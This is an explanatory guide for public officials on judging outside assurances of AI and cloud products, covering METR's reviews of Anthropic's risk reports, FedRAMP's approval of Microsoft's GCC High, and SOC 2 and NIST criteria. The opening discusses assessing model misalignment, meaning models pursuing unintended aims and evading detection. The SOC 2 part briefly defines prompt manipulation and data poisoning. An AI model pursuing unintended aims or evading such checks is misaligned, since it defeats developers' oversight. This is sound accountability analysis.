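Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state the review's limits before its findings. They call it "relatively lightweight" and say that they relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept all of its own conclusions. The review involved less access than even AAL-1, which includes hands-on testing.

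The subject was misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A salesperson could truthfully tell a city council that METR agreed the risk was low without mentioning these reservations, which a council member would find by reading the review.

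METR (2026) had been just as critical in the spring, when it reviewed an argument in Anthropic's February report that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

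The terms changed in October 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

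Better access did not let readers see more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

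Keeping the evidence confidential may be reasonable, since a company is unlikely to open its files to an assessor that is free to publish them. But readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the assessor more, so its independence matters more. Anthropic itself says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. The last objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who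 work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

METR's record is some evidence that it doesn't only try to please its clients, since it said publicly that a client's report failed to support the report's own conclusion. But in all three reviews METR ended up agreeing that the risk was low, and that is the part a busy reader remembers. Three reviews are too few to settle the question.

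For most officials, the scope of these reviews is a bigger limitation than their independence. The reviews are about catastrophes, so a city that buys a chatbot built on Claude can't learn from them whether the chatbot will explain the parking rules correctly.

### An early test at Carnegie Mellon

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University are working on an assessment much closer to an ordinary buyer's needs. Their assessor starts with a chart of who should be responsible for what at each stage of an AI system's life. The assessor then interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the system's users and the communities it affects, and examines data, models and test results. The assessor judges both how people did the work and the results against a rubric of good practice for each stage, then writes a report with recommendations.

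The team tried the method on a large private company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts experienced in assessing or governing AI. In the trials, the team found problems specific to each system that a certifier with a standard list of policies might have missed. They also learned that assessors need some flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

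This is encouraging but early. The researchers applied their own method, so the trials don't show that an ordinary assessor would get the same results, and nobody has yet followed the systems to see whether the recommendations improved them. The researchers call for larger and longer studies. If a vendor says it has used this method, an official should also check what "third party" means. The paper defines it as people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include employees from another department of the same company.

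### Five questions about the assessor

An official can put the following questions to the vendor and then check the answers with the assessor.

| Question | A reassuring answer | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid you, and did the fee depend on the result? | A fixed fee, ideally from the buyer or a common fund | Part of the fee was due only if the vendor passed |
| Who chose you, and did the vendor try anyone else first? | A buyer or an industry body made the choice | The vendor dropped an earlier assessor and won't explain why |
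| What did you ask to see, and what did the vendor refuse? | A list of both | "We had everything we needed" |
| Could the vendor stop you publishing, or edit the report? | The vendor could remove only confidential details, and the report mentions any important removals | The vendor owns the report and decides who reads it |
| How many applicants have you turned down? | A number, with an example of a common failing | None, or "that's confidential" |

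The answers about access and publication can be short. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says in one sentence that, unless the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. If a vendor refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues advise auditors to draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing material would have counted against the company. An official can do the same after checking for innocent reasons, such as a privacy law.

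An official can put the certifier's refusal rate into the formula from Gujarat. Suppose the official thinks that 70% of the vendors that apply for a certificate are sound. If the certifier refuses 2% of applicants, the official can be at most 71% confident that a certified vendor is sound (0.70 ÷ 0.98). If it refuses 20%, the limit rises to 88%. Confidence should be lower than these limits if some of the refused vendors were sound.

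Even a strict certifier might refuse almost no one, because certifiers usually let companies correct their faults before deciding. It might still have forced half its clients to improve, so the official should also ask how many applicants had to fix something serious first, and what it was. The applicants may also differ from vendors in general, since a company with a poor reputation has the most to gain from a seal. If 60% of unsound vendors buy an easily obtained seal but only 40% of sound vendors do, the likelihood ratio is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. An official who was 50% confident in a vendor should drop to 40% on seeing that seal.

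## Relying on another agency's approval: the FedRAMP record

An authorization looks like stronger evidence than a certificate because the official who signs it works for the government and earns nothing from the vendor. The best-known American scheme is FedRAMP (the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program), which has covered the security of cloud services since 2011. Auditors and journalists have examined it closely, so its failures are far better documented than those of any AI scheme. FedRAMP reviews a service's security, not the accuracy of a chatbot's answers, but officials could rely on one another's approvals in much the same way whatever they are reviewing.

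### One assessment, many agencies

Before FedRAMP, each federal agency vetted cloud services for itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same security rules differently. Under FedRAMP, a service goes through one assessment and other agencies reuse the result, an approach known as "do once, use many times". The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the programme. A vendor that takes the agency route, which GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes in detail, goes through roughly these steps:

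1. The vendor finds an agency that wants the service and will sponsor it.
2. The vendor writes a security plan that describes the system and its controls.
3. The vendor hires and pays an assessor that FedRAMP recognises. The assessor tests the controls and writes a report.
4. The vendor lists the faults the assessor found, with a date for fixing each one. This list is called a plan of action and milestones.
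5. The sponsoring agency reviews all these documents, known together as the package. If it accepts the remaining risk, it signs an "authority to operate", which lets its own staff use the service.
6. FedRAMP's office reviews the package and, if it is satisfied, marks the service as authorized.

Another agency can then read the package and sign its own authority to operate without paying for a new assessment. The agency still has to make that decision itself, because FedRAMP's label doesn't give anyone permission to use the service. Officials confused the two approvals often enough that in 2026 FedRAMP renamed its own label a "certification", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP also replaced its Low, Moderate and High levels, which reflect how much harm a breach would do, with Classes B, C and D, and added a Class A for beginners.

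FedRAMP lists services on a public website called the Marketplace, including services it hasn't finished reviewing, which have long been labeled "in process". The sponsor can use such a service from the day it signs at step 5, and other agencies can start using it before FedRAMP finishes step 6.

Agencies have used FedRAMP heavily. GAO counted 1,478 uses of FedRAMP authorizations by the 24 largest agencies in April 2023, up from 926 in July 2019. With 300 services authorized at the time, an average of about five agencies relied on each.

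### Microsoft's GCC High

Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a version of its Office 365 email, document and meeting software for sensitive government work. In March 2026 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published a history of FedRAMP's review of GCC High, based on internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

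The Justice Department sponsored GCC High. Microsoft hired an assessor, and the department did its own evaluation. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, the department's deputy chief information officer, approved the service and soon deployed it across the department. Her approval put it on the Marketplace as "in process", and FedRAMP's office received the package that April.

In theory, FedRAMP had little left to do, but GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) had just reported gaps in packages that agencies had approved, and FedRAMP's reviewers had started to review packages more closely. They asked Microsoft for data-flow diagrams, which show how information travels between servers and where the system encrypts it (scrambles it so that a thief can't read it). Microsoft said drawing these for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers told it to start with email.

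Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy, but it didn't show where along the data's path the encryption happened. The reviewers supplied a template, but the diagrams Microsoft sent back never had enough detail for them. Former reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided this information.

John Bergin, who handled the talks for Microsoft, blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for such drawings. "There was always something missing," he said. Vendors do need to know what a reviewer wants, but the template should have made much of that clear. People who had worked on Microsoft's government services gave another explanation. They said the company's own engineers had trouble mapping products built on decades-old code.

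The assessors also had doubts, according to one former reviewer. In 2020 Microsoft's first assessor, Coalfire, and its replacement, Kratos, both reportedly told FedRAMP privately that they could hardly get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP encouraged assessors to raise such concerns confidentially because it knew that a firm might not want to criticise a client in an official report.

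Kratos denies this account. It told ProPublica that it would never sign off on a product it couldn't fully vet, that Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams, and that its talks with FedRAMP were ordinary collaboration. Coalfire didn't answer the reporters' questions. FedRAMP later put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can lead to a firm losing its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training. The plan shows that FedRAMP thought Kratos was too easy on Microsoft, but it doesn't prove that Kratos privately agreed.

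In the summer of 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, and stole emails from the commerce secretary and other officials. FedRAMP had authorized GCC years earlier. After a call from the White House, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, concluded that he had its backing to hold Microsoft to the same standard as everyone else. He ended the GCC High review in October. He wrote to Microsoft that his staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions, and still didn't have the diagrams. To get an authorization, the company would have to start again.

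Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that the assessor and the department had already reviewed GCC High and that FedRAMP should essentially accept their findings. Rogers supported him. In 2024 a new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review with a new team, which put the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence.

The new team got through only two services, the email system and Teams, but found fundamental problems, including with how Microsoft scanned for weaknesses and how promptly it fixed them. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

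FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024. The team wrote in its summary that a refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". FedRAMP set conditions for continued oversight and attached a cover report to the package. In the report, it listed the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks, and advised agencies to review the package carefully and take their questions to Microsoft.

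Microsoft says that it has met the conditions and that FedRAMP never gave it the team's harshest feedback. In *Built on Trust*, Microsoft vice president Paul Lorimer (2026) called the reporting flawed and the review "comprehensive and exhaustive". He correctly added that authorizations normally come with a plan for fixing remaining problems. "Exhaustive" is harder to defend because FedRAMP's last team examined two services, although Lorimer was also counting work by the assessors and the Justice Department. GSA didn't answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High, but said that FedRAMP had made significant reforms since the service arrived in 2020.

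ProPublica reports no break-in to GCC High through these gaps. The case shows that FedRAMP approved a service without knowing whether it was secure, not that the service was insecure. At least one unknown mattered. In 2025 Justice officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the system, although the department generally allowed only US citizens to do such work. The security plan Microsoft had given the department didn't mention foreign engineers. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. It no longer uses engineers in China for this work.

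### What a buyer could see

An official outside these meetings had a much more reassuring account. In April 2024, six months after Conrad ended the review, the Microsoft security architect Richard Wakeman (2024) told customers in *Support for FedRAMP in Microsoft 365 Government (GCC High)* that Kratos had "successfully assessed" the package. He wrote that Microsoft was working with FedRAMP on any "outstanding administrative concerns", and he cited approvals by the Justice Department, the FBI and other agencies as evidence that the service met the High standard.

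| Period | What a buyer could see | What FedRAMP's reviewers knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2023 | An "in process" listing, and the Justice Department already using the service | They hadn't got past the email system |
| April 2024 | Microsoft's assurance that only "administrative concerns" might remain | FedRAMP had ended the review because it couldn't see the security gaps |
| Since December 2024 | FedRAMP's approval at the High level | The last team had worked through two services and had no confidence in the whole |

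In November 2026 the summary on FedRAMP's listing for GCC High gave its status ("FedRAMP Certified"), the date, the class (D) and the number of agency authorizations (four), but no warning. The class could mislead a buyer, because FedRAMP's guide describes Class D as needing the deepest assessment. The guide also explains that a class reflects how much information the package contains, not how secure the product is, but a busy official is unlikely to look that up.

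An official without technical training who read the cover report would have learned that the reviewers had found faults, that they couldn't say what else might be wrong, and that the buyer needed to question Microsoft. The listing didn't include this information.

The report is harder to get. According to Lorimer, chief information officers of federal agencies can see Microsoft's full package through FedRAMP. Other buyers had to ask Microsoft, which would share its evidence only with existing customers, under a confidentiality agreement. The documents Wakeman listed came from Microsoft and its assessors and did not include FedRAMP's own verdict, so a city would have to ask for that by name.

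### Why so many reviews added so little

An assessor, the Justice Department, several other agencies and FedRAMP all formally approved GCC High. These approvals would be strong evidence of its security if each approver had checked it separately. Suppose an agency that examines a service properly has a 30% chance of finding a particular serious flaw. If ten agencies examine it independently, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 97% (1 − 0.7^10). If one agency examines it and nine copy the decision, the chance is still 30%. The Marketplace shows ten approvals in both cases.

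The ten approvals of GCC High were more like copies than separate checks. The assessors depended on what Microsoft would show them. Other agencies treated the Justice Department's decision as a sign that the service met federal standards. Microsoft then cited the department and the assessor to FedRAMP, which relented and approved the service largely because so many agencies were using it. An agency that now relies on FedRAMP's approval is relying partly on other agencies' earlier decisions to buy the product.

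The number of approvals can be much larger than four. FedRAMP's 2026 listing for the cheaper GCC, *Microsoft 365 Government Community Cloud & Supporting Services*, showed 97 authorizations. A buyer can't tell from that number how many agencies checked the service.

Letting agencies use a service before FedRAMP has finished is sensible if the review takes a few weeks, but this one took more than four and a half years. Each new customer gave the government another reason not to refuse approval. By the end, the Justice Department couldn't easily leave, because replacing a department-wide system is expensive and technically difficult. Without FedRAMP's approval, Rogers would also have had to take the blame for a serious breach. Defence contractors had bought GCC High too, and some worried that they were breaking their contracts by using it. Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay.

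That pressure also makes the approval weaker evidence. If FedRAMP would have authorized GCC High whether or not it was secure, the likelihood ratio of the authorization was about 1, and a buyer should learn almost nothing from it. The warning in the cover report was much more informative, because satisfied reviewers would have had no need to include one. Low introductory prices can create the same dependence, and in 2025 vendors offered federal agencies several AI tools for a dollar or less, as ProPublica notes in an article on lessons for buying AI.

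Through the assessors' private channel, FedRAMP heard about problems it might otherwise have missed. But people who had worked with the programme told ProPublica that the channel undermined the idea of an independent assessor. It also didn't help agencies that read only the assessor's official report. GSA said that paying assessors this way doesn't create an "inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who behave professionally, and that assessors should put any concerns in the formal report so that the vendor can fix the problem. That process is clearly better, but FedRAMP encouraged private warnings because it expected some assessors not to follow it.

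FedRAMP also had very few people. The 480 hours it spent on GCC High before the halt equal 12 weeks of full-time work by one person, spread over three and a half years. Microsoft could wait much longer than that. The Trump administration's cuts have since reduced the programme's staff and funding, and in early 2026 it had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million. FedRAMP (2025) described hiring and keeping qualified staff as its biggest risk, with nearly ten full-time posts empty. FedRAMP's *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) announced that the programme was recruiting cloud security engineers, which should help if it can fill the posts.

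### What FedRAMP has achieved

ProPublica calls the approval of GCC High highly unusual, so it is a poor basis for judging several hundred other authorizations. GAO's audits give a broader picture. In the 2019 audit, almost half of the 24 agencies said that FedRAMP had improved the security of their data. This was their opinion rather than a measurement, but they had no obvious reason to overstate the benefit.

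GAO also reviewed files from four agencies and found faults in every agency's files, such as security plans that didn't fully describe the controls and reports that didn't summarise the test results. An agency that relied on those files would have lacked the same information. The four agencies have since fixed most of the faults, and GAO lists 20 of its 25 recommendations as carried out.

Fifteen of the 24 agencies told GAO in 2019 that they had used services without a FedRAMP authorization, 247 services in all. Nine agencies reported doing so in the last three months of 2022. These services may have been secure, but no other agency could reuse the work of checking them.

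Reuse probably saves a lot of money. Agencies told GAO that sponsoring a service usually cost them between $69,000 and $400,000, and Veterans Affairs put its average at about $380,000. Vendors spent between $300,000 and $3.7 million. According to FedRAMP, agencies reused existing authorizations 350 times in the 2025 fiscal year. If each reuse saved only $69,000, the total would be about $24 million, more than twice FedRAMP's current budget. This estimate is rough because the agencies calculated their costs differently and reusing a package properly also takes work.

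Some agencies don't trust the shared approvals enough to get these savings. David Hinchman, who directs GAO's work on information technology, told Federal News Network that trust between agencies was "not working as well" as people would like, though GAO couldn't establish why. One possible reason is that agencies can't tell from the Marketplace which approvals were based on careful work. A cautious agency will then repeat checks that someone has already done well, and an agency in a hurry will accept an approval even if some checks were never done.

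FedRAMP's reviews do find problems. One GCC High reviewer told Justice officials that whenever the team had seen inside one of Microsoft's black boxes, it had found an issue. Vendors told GAO that they had to update their infrastructure to meet the federal requirements, which cost them money but presumably benefited their customers. FedRAMP also found that its messages about a government emergency directive had systematically failed to reach vendors, because the vendors weren't maintaining their security inboxes. Vendors now have to receive and deal with such messages to keep their certification, and FedRAMP regularly tests whether they do (FedRAMP, 2026).

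### The redesign of 2025 and 2026

Slow reviews also do harm because agencies either wait for software they need or use it without an authorization. In late 2024, a final authorization took more than a year, and sometimes nearly two. Almost 90 services were waiting, and only a little more than 350 had completed the process over 13 years.

FedRAMP assigned nearly all its staff to the queue. Its board also changed the purpose of the final review from trying to eliminate all risk to making sure that agencies had the information to judge the risk for themselves. By September 2025 the queue was gone, final reviews took less than 30 days, and FedRAMP had issued a record 144 authorizations in a year.

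In March 2025 GSA also announced a new route called FedRAMP 20x, in which automated evidence replaces much of the paperwork. In the older route, Rev5, a vendor might write in its security plan that all employees need a second proof of identity to log in. A 20x vendor could instead run a program that checks every account each day and shows the result. A 20x vendor also doesn't need an agency sponsor, and FedRAMP aims to decide within 30 days.

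The results so far are promising but small. The first pilot had produced 13 authorizations from 27 submissions by September 2025. A second pilot, for the Moderate level, had 14 qualifying submissions, and FedRAMP approved the first in March 2026 and six more by late April. FedRAMP opened 20x to vendors generally that summer (*Propelling Change*, 2026) and will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027. It granted the first full 20x certification at Class C on 2 November 2026, so almost nobody has experience relying on one.

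Services like GCC High can't use the new route yet. FedRAMP opened it first to Classes A to C and, according to FedScoop, planned a Class D pilot for the first half of fiscal year 2027.

Automated checks might have helped with part of the GCC High review. They can easily measure how often a vendor scans for weaknesses and how quickly it fixes them, without anyone having to draw a diagram. But an automated check covers only the systems that the vendor connects to it, and somebody still has to decide whether it is the right check. According to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*, vendors under the new rules largely define and justify their own security methods. As with SOC 2, two vendors with the same label could have quite different safeguards.

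FedRAMP has been open about problems in its 20x pilots. Its *20x Phase 1 Recap* describes submissions that ranged from extremely good to "terribly confusing". Assessors in the second pilot liked working more closely with FedRAMP and the vendors but weren't sure how deeply they were supposed to test.

The main dispute is about what FedRAMP is for. GSA told ProPublica that its role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide. Under a 2024 White House memo, FedRAMP was also supposed to have the expertise to analyse and validate vendors' security claims. Some former staff call it a rubber stamp, and Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write the memo, says the public won't accept FedRAMP as a "paper-pusher" when something goes wrong.

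GSA's argument is reasonable because only the agency knows what information it will put into a service, and a service that is safe enough for a public events calendar may not be safe enough for court records. But the arrangement works only if agencies read the packages, and many don't have the staff to do so. The results FedRAMP published for 2025 don't show whether the arrangement works, because they cover approvals and waiting times but not how many vendors FedRAMP refused or how many flaws its reviews missed.

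A vendor that says "the federal government has confirmed our product is secure" is claiming more for a FedRAMP authorization than GSA, the agency that runs FedRAMP, does.

### Checking an approval before relying on it

The official can start with the vendor's Marketplace listing. In July 2026 FedRAMP added a history of each certification and a clear sign that a vendor is under a corrective action plan. In November it added a list of the outside resources a service depends on and whether FedRAMP has certified them. But it has stopped publishing its figures on reuse, and several of the labels mean less than a buyer might expect.

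| Label | What it tells a buyer |
|---|---|
| Initial Implementation | The vendor has started. Any cloud vendor can ask for this listing, so it isn't an approval |
| In Process | Somebody is still reviewing the service |
| Class A | The vendor may have qualified with an existing report, such as a SOC 2 |
| Rev5 | The assessment describes one point in time and rests mainly on paperwork |
| 20x Pilot | The vendor passed a trial version of the new process |
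| In Remediation | The vendor is certified but has something to put right |

A federal official can next ask the agency's chief information officer for the package, and a city or school district can ask the vendor before signing anything. The request should name four documents: any cover report or conditions from FedRAMP, the assessor's report, the plan of action and milestones, and the list of controls the customer has to operate. A vendor that shares evidence only with paying customers can at least say in writing whether FedRAMP attached conditions and what they are.

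A nonexpert can learn a lot from the plan of action by counting the overdue fixes. If the vendor has 40 open faults and 15 are past the date it set for fixing them, it is falling behind. The official can ask which of the 15 affect the service the office wants to buy. Comparing the list with one from six months earlier also helps, because a vendor can hide delays by moving the dates.

Then the official should find out what the reviewers didn't examine. Wakeman's list of the Office 365 services in GCC High has 18 entries, some of them minor components, and FedRAMP's last team worked through two. The team examined email, though it wasn't happy with it, but never reached SharePoint. An office that wanted to store documents in SharePoint would therefore have been buying a service the team hadn't examined. The official should ask the vendor, "Which of the services in our order did FedRAMP's own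 reviewers examine, and what did they ask for that they didn't get?"

The same question is worth asking the assessor without the vendor present. If the former reviewer's account is right, Microsoft's assessors were franker when their client wasn't listening. An assessor may still say nothing critical to a stranger, so an answer without criticism isn't strong evidence that there were no problems.

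Finally, the official should call two or three agencies that already use the service and ask what they checked themselves before approving it. The answers can differ a great deal. Asking whether they are happy with the service is less useful, because it will mostly produce opinions about convenience.

| What the earlier adopter did | What its approval adds |
|---|---|
| Tested the service itself, or paid its own tester | A separate check, and probably some findings to ask for |
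| Read the package and questioned the vendor | Some protection against gaps, but little against false statements |
| Saw that the service was on the Marketplace | Nothing beyond the listing |
| Started using the service before the review ended | Nothing by itself, and the agency may now have a stake in defending its choice |

If all three agencies relied on the same earlier approval, the official has found only one check. The official can also ask how hard it would be for each agency to stop using the service. An agency that could leave within a month has less reason to convince itself that the service is satisfactory than one that has moved 100,000 accounts to it.

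An office can get into the same position. If it buys an "in process" service because the approval is supposedly a few months away, it should keep the old system running, limit the number of users and leave out its most sensitive records until the review ends. It should also decide in advance when it will leave if the approval hasn't come, and choose a date when leaving will still be easy.

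## Deciding which lessons from cloud security apply to AI

Most AI products are cloud services. A chatbot vendor stores residents' questions on servers and needs logins, encryption and backups, just as an email provider does. An official can therefore apply what cloud buyers have learned to the vendor's claim that it protects residents' data. It is much harder to justify applying those lessons to the claim that the chatbot works, because FedRAMP reviews security, not whether a chatbot's answers are right.

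### What a security authorization covers

OpenAI (2026) announced in April that it had received FedRAMP Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform through the new 20x route. An agency that asks for the authorization package can read what the assessment covered, which features the authorized version supports, and which security tasks OpenAI expects the customer to do.

OpenAI says agencies already use AI to speed up permits, draft letters to residents and support public health analysis. The same authorization covers the service for all these uses. An agency can use it to learn how OpenAI keeps outsiders away from the draft letters, but not whether a letter gives the right appeal deadline.

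FedRAMP doesn't ask about accuracy when it decides which AI services to review first, either. In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began giving priority to conversational AI services that met five conditions:

- They had business features such as single sign-on and control over what each employee can access.
- They kept customers' data separate and protected.
- At least five of the largest agencies wanted them, or the government's council of chief information officers had recommended them.
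- Agencies could buy them through an existing GSA purchasing schedule.
- They could meet the requirements for a 20x authorization within two months.

These are sensible conditions for a security programme with a long queue. But if a vendor advertises that the government "prioritized" its AI, a buyer could easily take this as praise for the product. The third condition mostly measures demand, which is weak evidence of quality, as the GCC High case showed.

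The authorization may also cover less of an AI product than a buyer expects. Moveworks, a company that sells AI tools, warns that some vendors offer an authorized front end but do the AI processing on services that have no authorization. A city can ask the vendor to name every company that receives a resident's question, then check that the assessment covered each one.

The authorized version of a product can also differ from the commercial one, so an official who tries the commercial version may be trying a somewhat different product. OpenAI, for example, says it is still "narrowing the gap" between its two versions.

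### The AI gap in SOC 2

None of the current SOC 2 criteria were written for AI, but a vendor can still list controls that involve AI and have an accountant test them. For example, a vendor might list the control "we test every new version of the model for accuracy before release". The accountant picks six releases, finds a test record for each and writes "no exceptions noted". The model might have performed badly, scoring only 71% in all six tests, but the accountant would still find no exceptions because the control only requires the vendor to run the tests.

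The table compares what the two documents can contribute to a city's questions about a chatbot, assuming that the chatbot is within their scope.

| The city's question | SOC 2 report | FedRAMP authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Can other customers read our residents' questions? | Tests of the vendor's access controls | An assessment of access controls and data separation |
| Will the service stay up during a storm? | Tests of backup and recovery, if the vendor added the availability category | An assessment of backup and recovery |
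| Did the vendor test the latest model before releasing it? | An answer only if the vendor listed this as a control | Perhaps a check that the change didn't weaken security |
| Are the answers correct? | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |
| Are the answers worse in Spanish? | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |

The AICPA has started to fill part of this gap. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes draft criteria with new "points of focus" on AI, including how a company governs its AI, monitors its models and manages training data. Two of the points concern prompt manipulation, in which an attacker words a request so that the model misbehaves, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA is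 also proposing new criteria for the vendor's description of its system.

Under the existing criteria, a vendor's controls don't have to address every point of focus, as the accounting firm Baker Tilly explains in *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*. The vendor and the accountant decide whether the controls meet the criterion as a whole. If the AICPA keeps this rule for the new criteria, two vendors could both get clean reports even if only one of them monitors its model.

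The change will also take time. The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, and the criteria, if approved, would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027. An engagement starting in January 2028 and covering a full year would not produce a report until early 2029. Accountants may adopt the criteria early, so an official who receives a SOC 2 report on an AI product should ask which edition the accountant used and which tested controls involved AI.

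Accountants will need new skills to test these controls well. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, the outline of a training session, lists the audit team's competence among the AI issues that firms should consider, and model reliability and bias among the risks to monitor. But even a highly skilled accountant who checks that a vendor monitors bias hasn't measured the bias.

### NIST's security overlays for AI

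FedRAMP's older Rev5 route is built on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. For example, one control covers detecting unauthorized changes to software. An AI overlay could explain how to apply that control to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes planned overlays for five situations: using a generative AI assistant, using predictive AI, using a single AI agent, using several agents together, and developing AI. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026. In October 2026 the project's page still listed no full draft.

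The page announced a new name for the overlays, which used to be called COSAiS, for "Securing AI Systems". An executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Officials may therefore see either name in a vendor's documents, and "SI" doesn't mean the product is more advanced.

No vendor can comply with the overlays yet, so any current claim of compliance is false. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP ATO for AI Platforms* makes this point and adds that FedRAMP has not announced plans to adopt the overlays. Elevate sells compliance advice to AI vendors, so it has no obvious reason to play down new rules.

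The finished overlays should help with security. NIST designed them to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, which roughly means that outsiders can't read the information, nobody can secretly change it, and the people who need it can get it. Integrity in this sense doesn't include accuracy, so an assessor using the overlays might establish that nobody had tampered with a model that had been giving residents wrong answers since its first day.

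### How a model differs from a control

The table can help officials decide whether the methods that work for cloud security controls also work for AI answers. It lists five differences between controls and answers, with a verdict on the cloud lesson that each one affects.

| Difference | Cloud security | AI behaviour | The cloud lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | In each case, a control operated or it didn't | Answers vary with the topic, language and wording | "A clean sample rules out frequent failures" **weakens** |
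| Criteria | Assessors have long-established lists | Nobody has a common standard for a good answer | "Vendors with the same label passed similar checks" **fails** |
| Change | An update usually leaves most controls in place | An update can change any answer | "A report is useful for about a year" **fails** |
| Use | The same safeguard protects many kinds of information | A model can be good at one task and bad at another | "Assess once, use many times" **fails**, except for security |
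| Reporting | A break-in may leave records, and the law may require the vendor to report it | A wrong answer can look just like a right one | "No reported incidents is mildly reassuring" **weakens** |

Variation matters because of how assessors choose their samples. An accountant who tests whether a company removes departing employees' access can draw cases from a complete list of leavers, but nobody has a list of the questions residents will ask a chatbot next year. Suppose a chatbot is right 97% of the time in English and 80% in Spanish. If 5% of the vendor's test questions are in Spanish, the chatbot scores about 96%. In a city where 40% of the questions are in Spanish, it scores about 90%. The error rate in the city is about two and a half times the vendor's figure, even though that figure was accurate for the questions the vendor tested.

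This difference is one of degree. Security controls can also work on one system and fail on another, which is why scope matters so much in a SOC 2 report. The lesson about sampling still applies to AI, though less strongly, if the test questions resemble the buyer's own.

The lack of common criteria is a bigger problem for AI than for cloud security. SOC 2 labels are hard to compare because vendors choose their own controls, but an accountant can still say whether a particular control worked. With a chatbot, two assessors may disagree about whether a correct answer that leaves out an exception counts as a failure. Better criteria could eventually settle such disagreements, at least for narrow tasks such as quoting the right parking fine.

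Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of an AI system may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change. Few buyers will receive anything so precise, but they can ask the assessor which changes to the product would make the report out of date. If a new model would, they can ask the vendor when it last installed one.

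Federal buyers get some protection from FedRAMP's rules on significant changes. Elevate says retraining a model can count as one, which means the vendor has to analyse the security risks before the change and an assessor checks the result afterwards. OpenAI also uses FedRAMP's notification process when it adds features to its authorized service. But the check is for weaker security, so a new model that is worse at explaining benefit rules could pass it. A city using the commercial version might not hear about the change.

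The difference in use undermines the main economic argument for FedRAMP, that one assessment can serve many agencies. Encryption protects every file equally well, so an agency with more sensitive files mainly has to decide whether the protection is strong enough. But a language model that summarises meetings well may still be bad at deciding who qualifies for housing assistance. So another city's approval of the same model is useful evidence about the model's answers only if that city uses it for a similar task, with similar residents.

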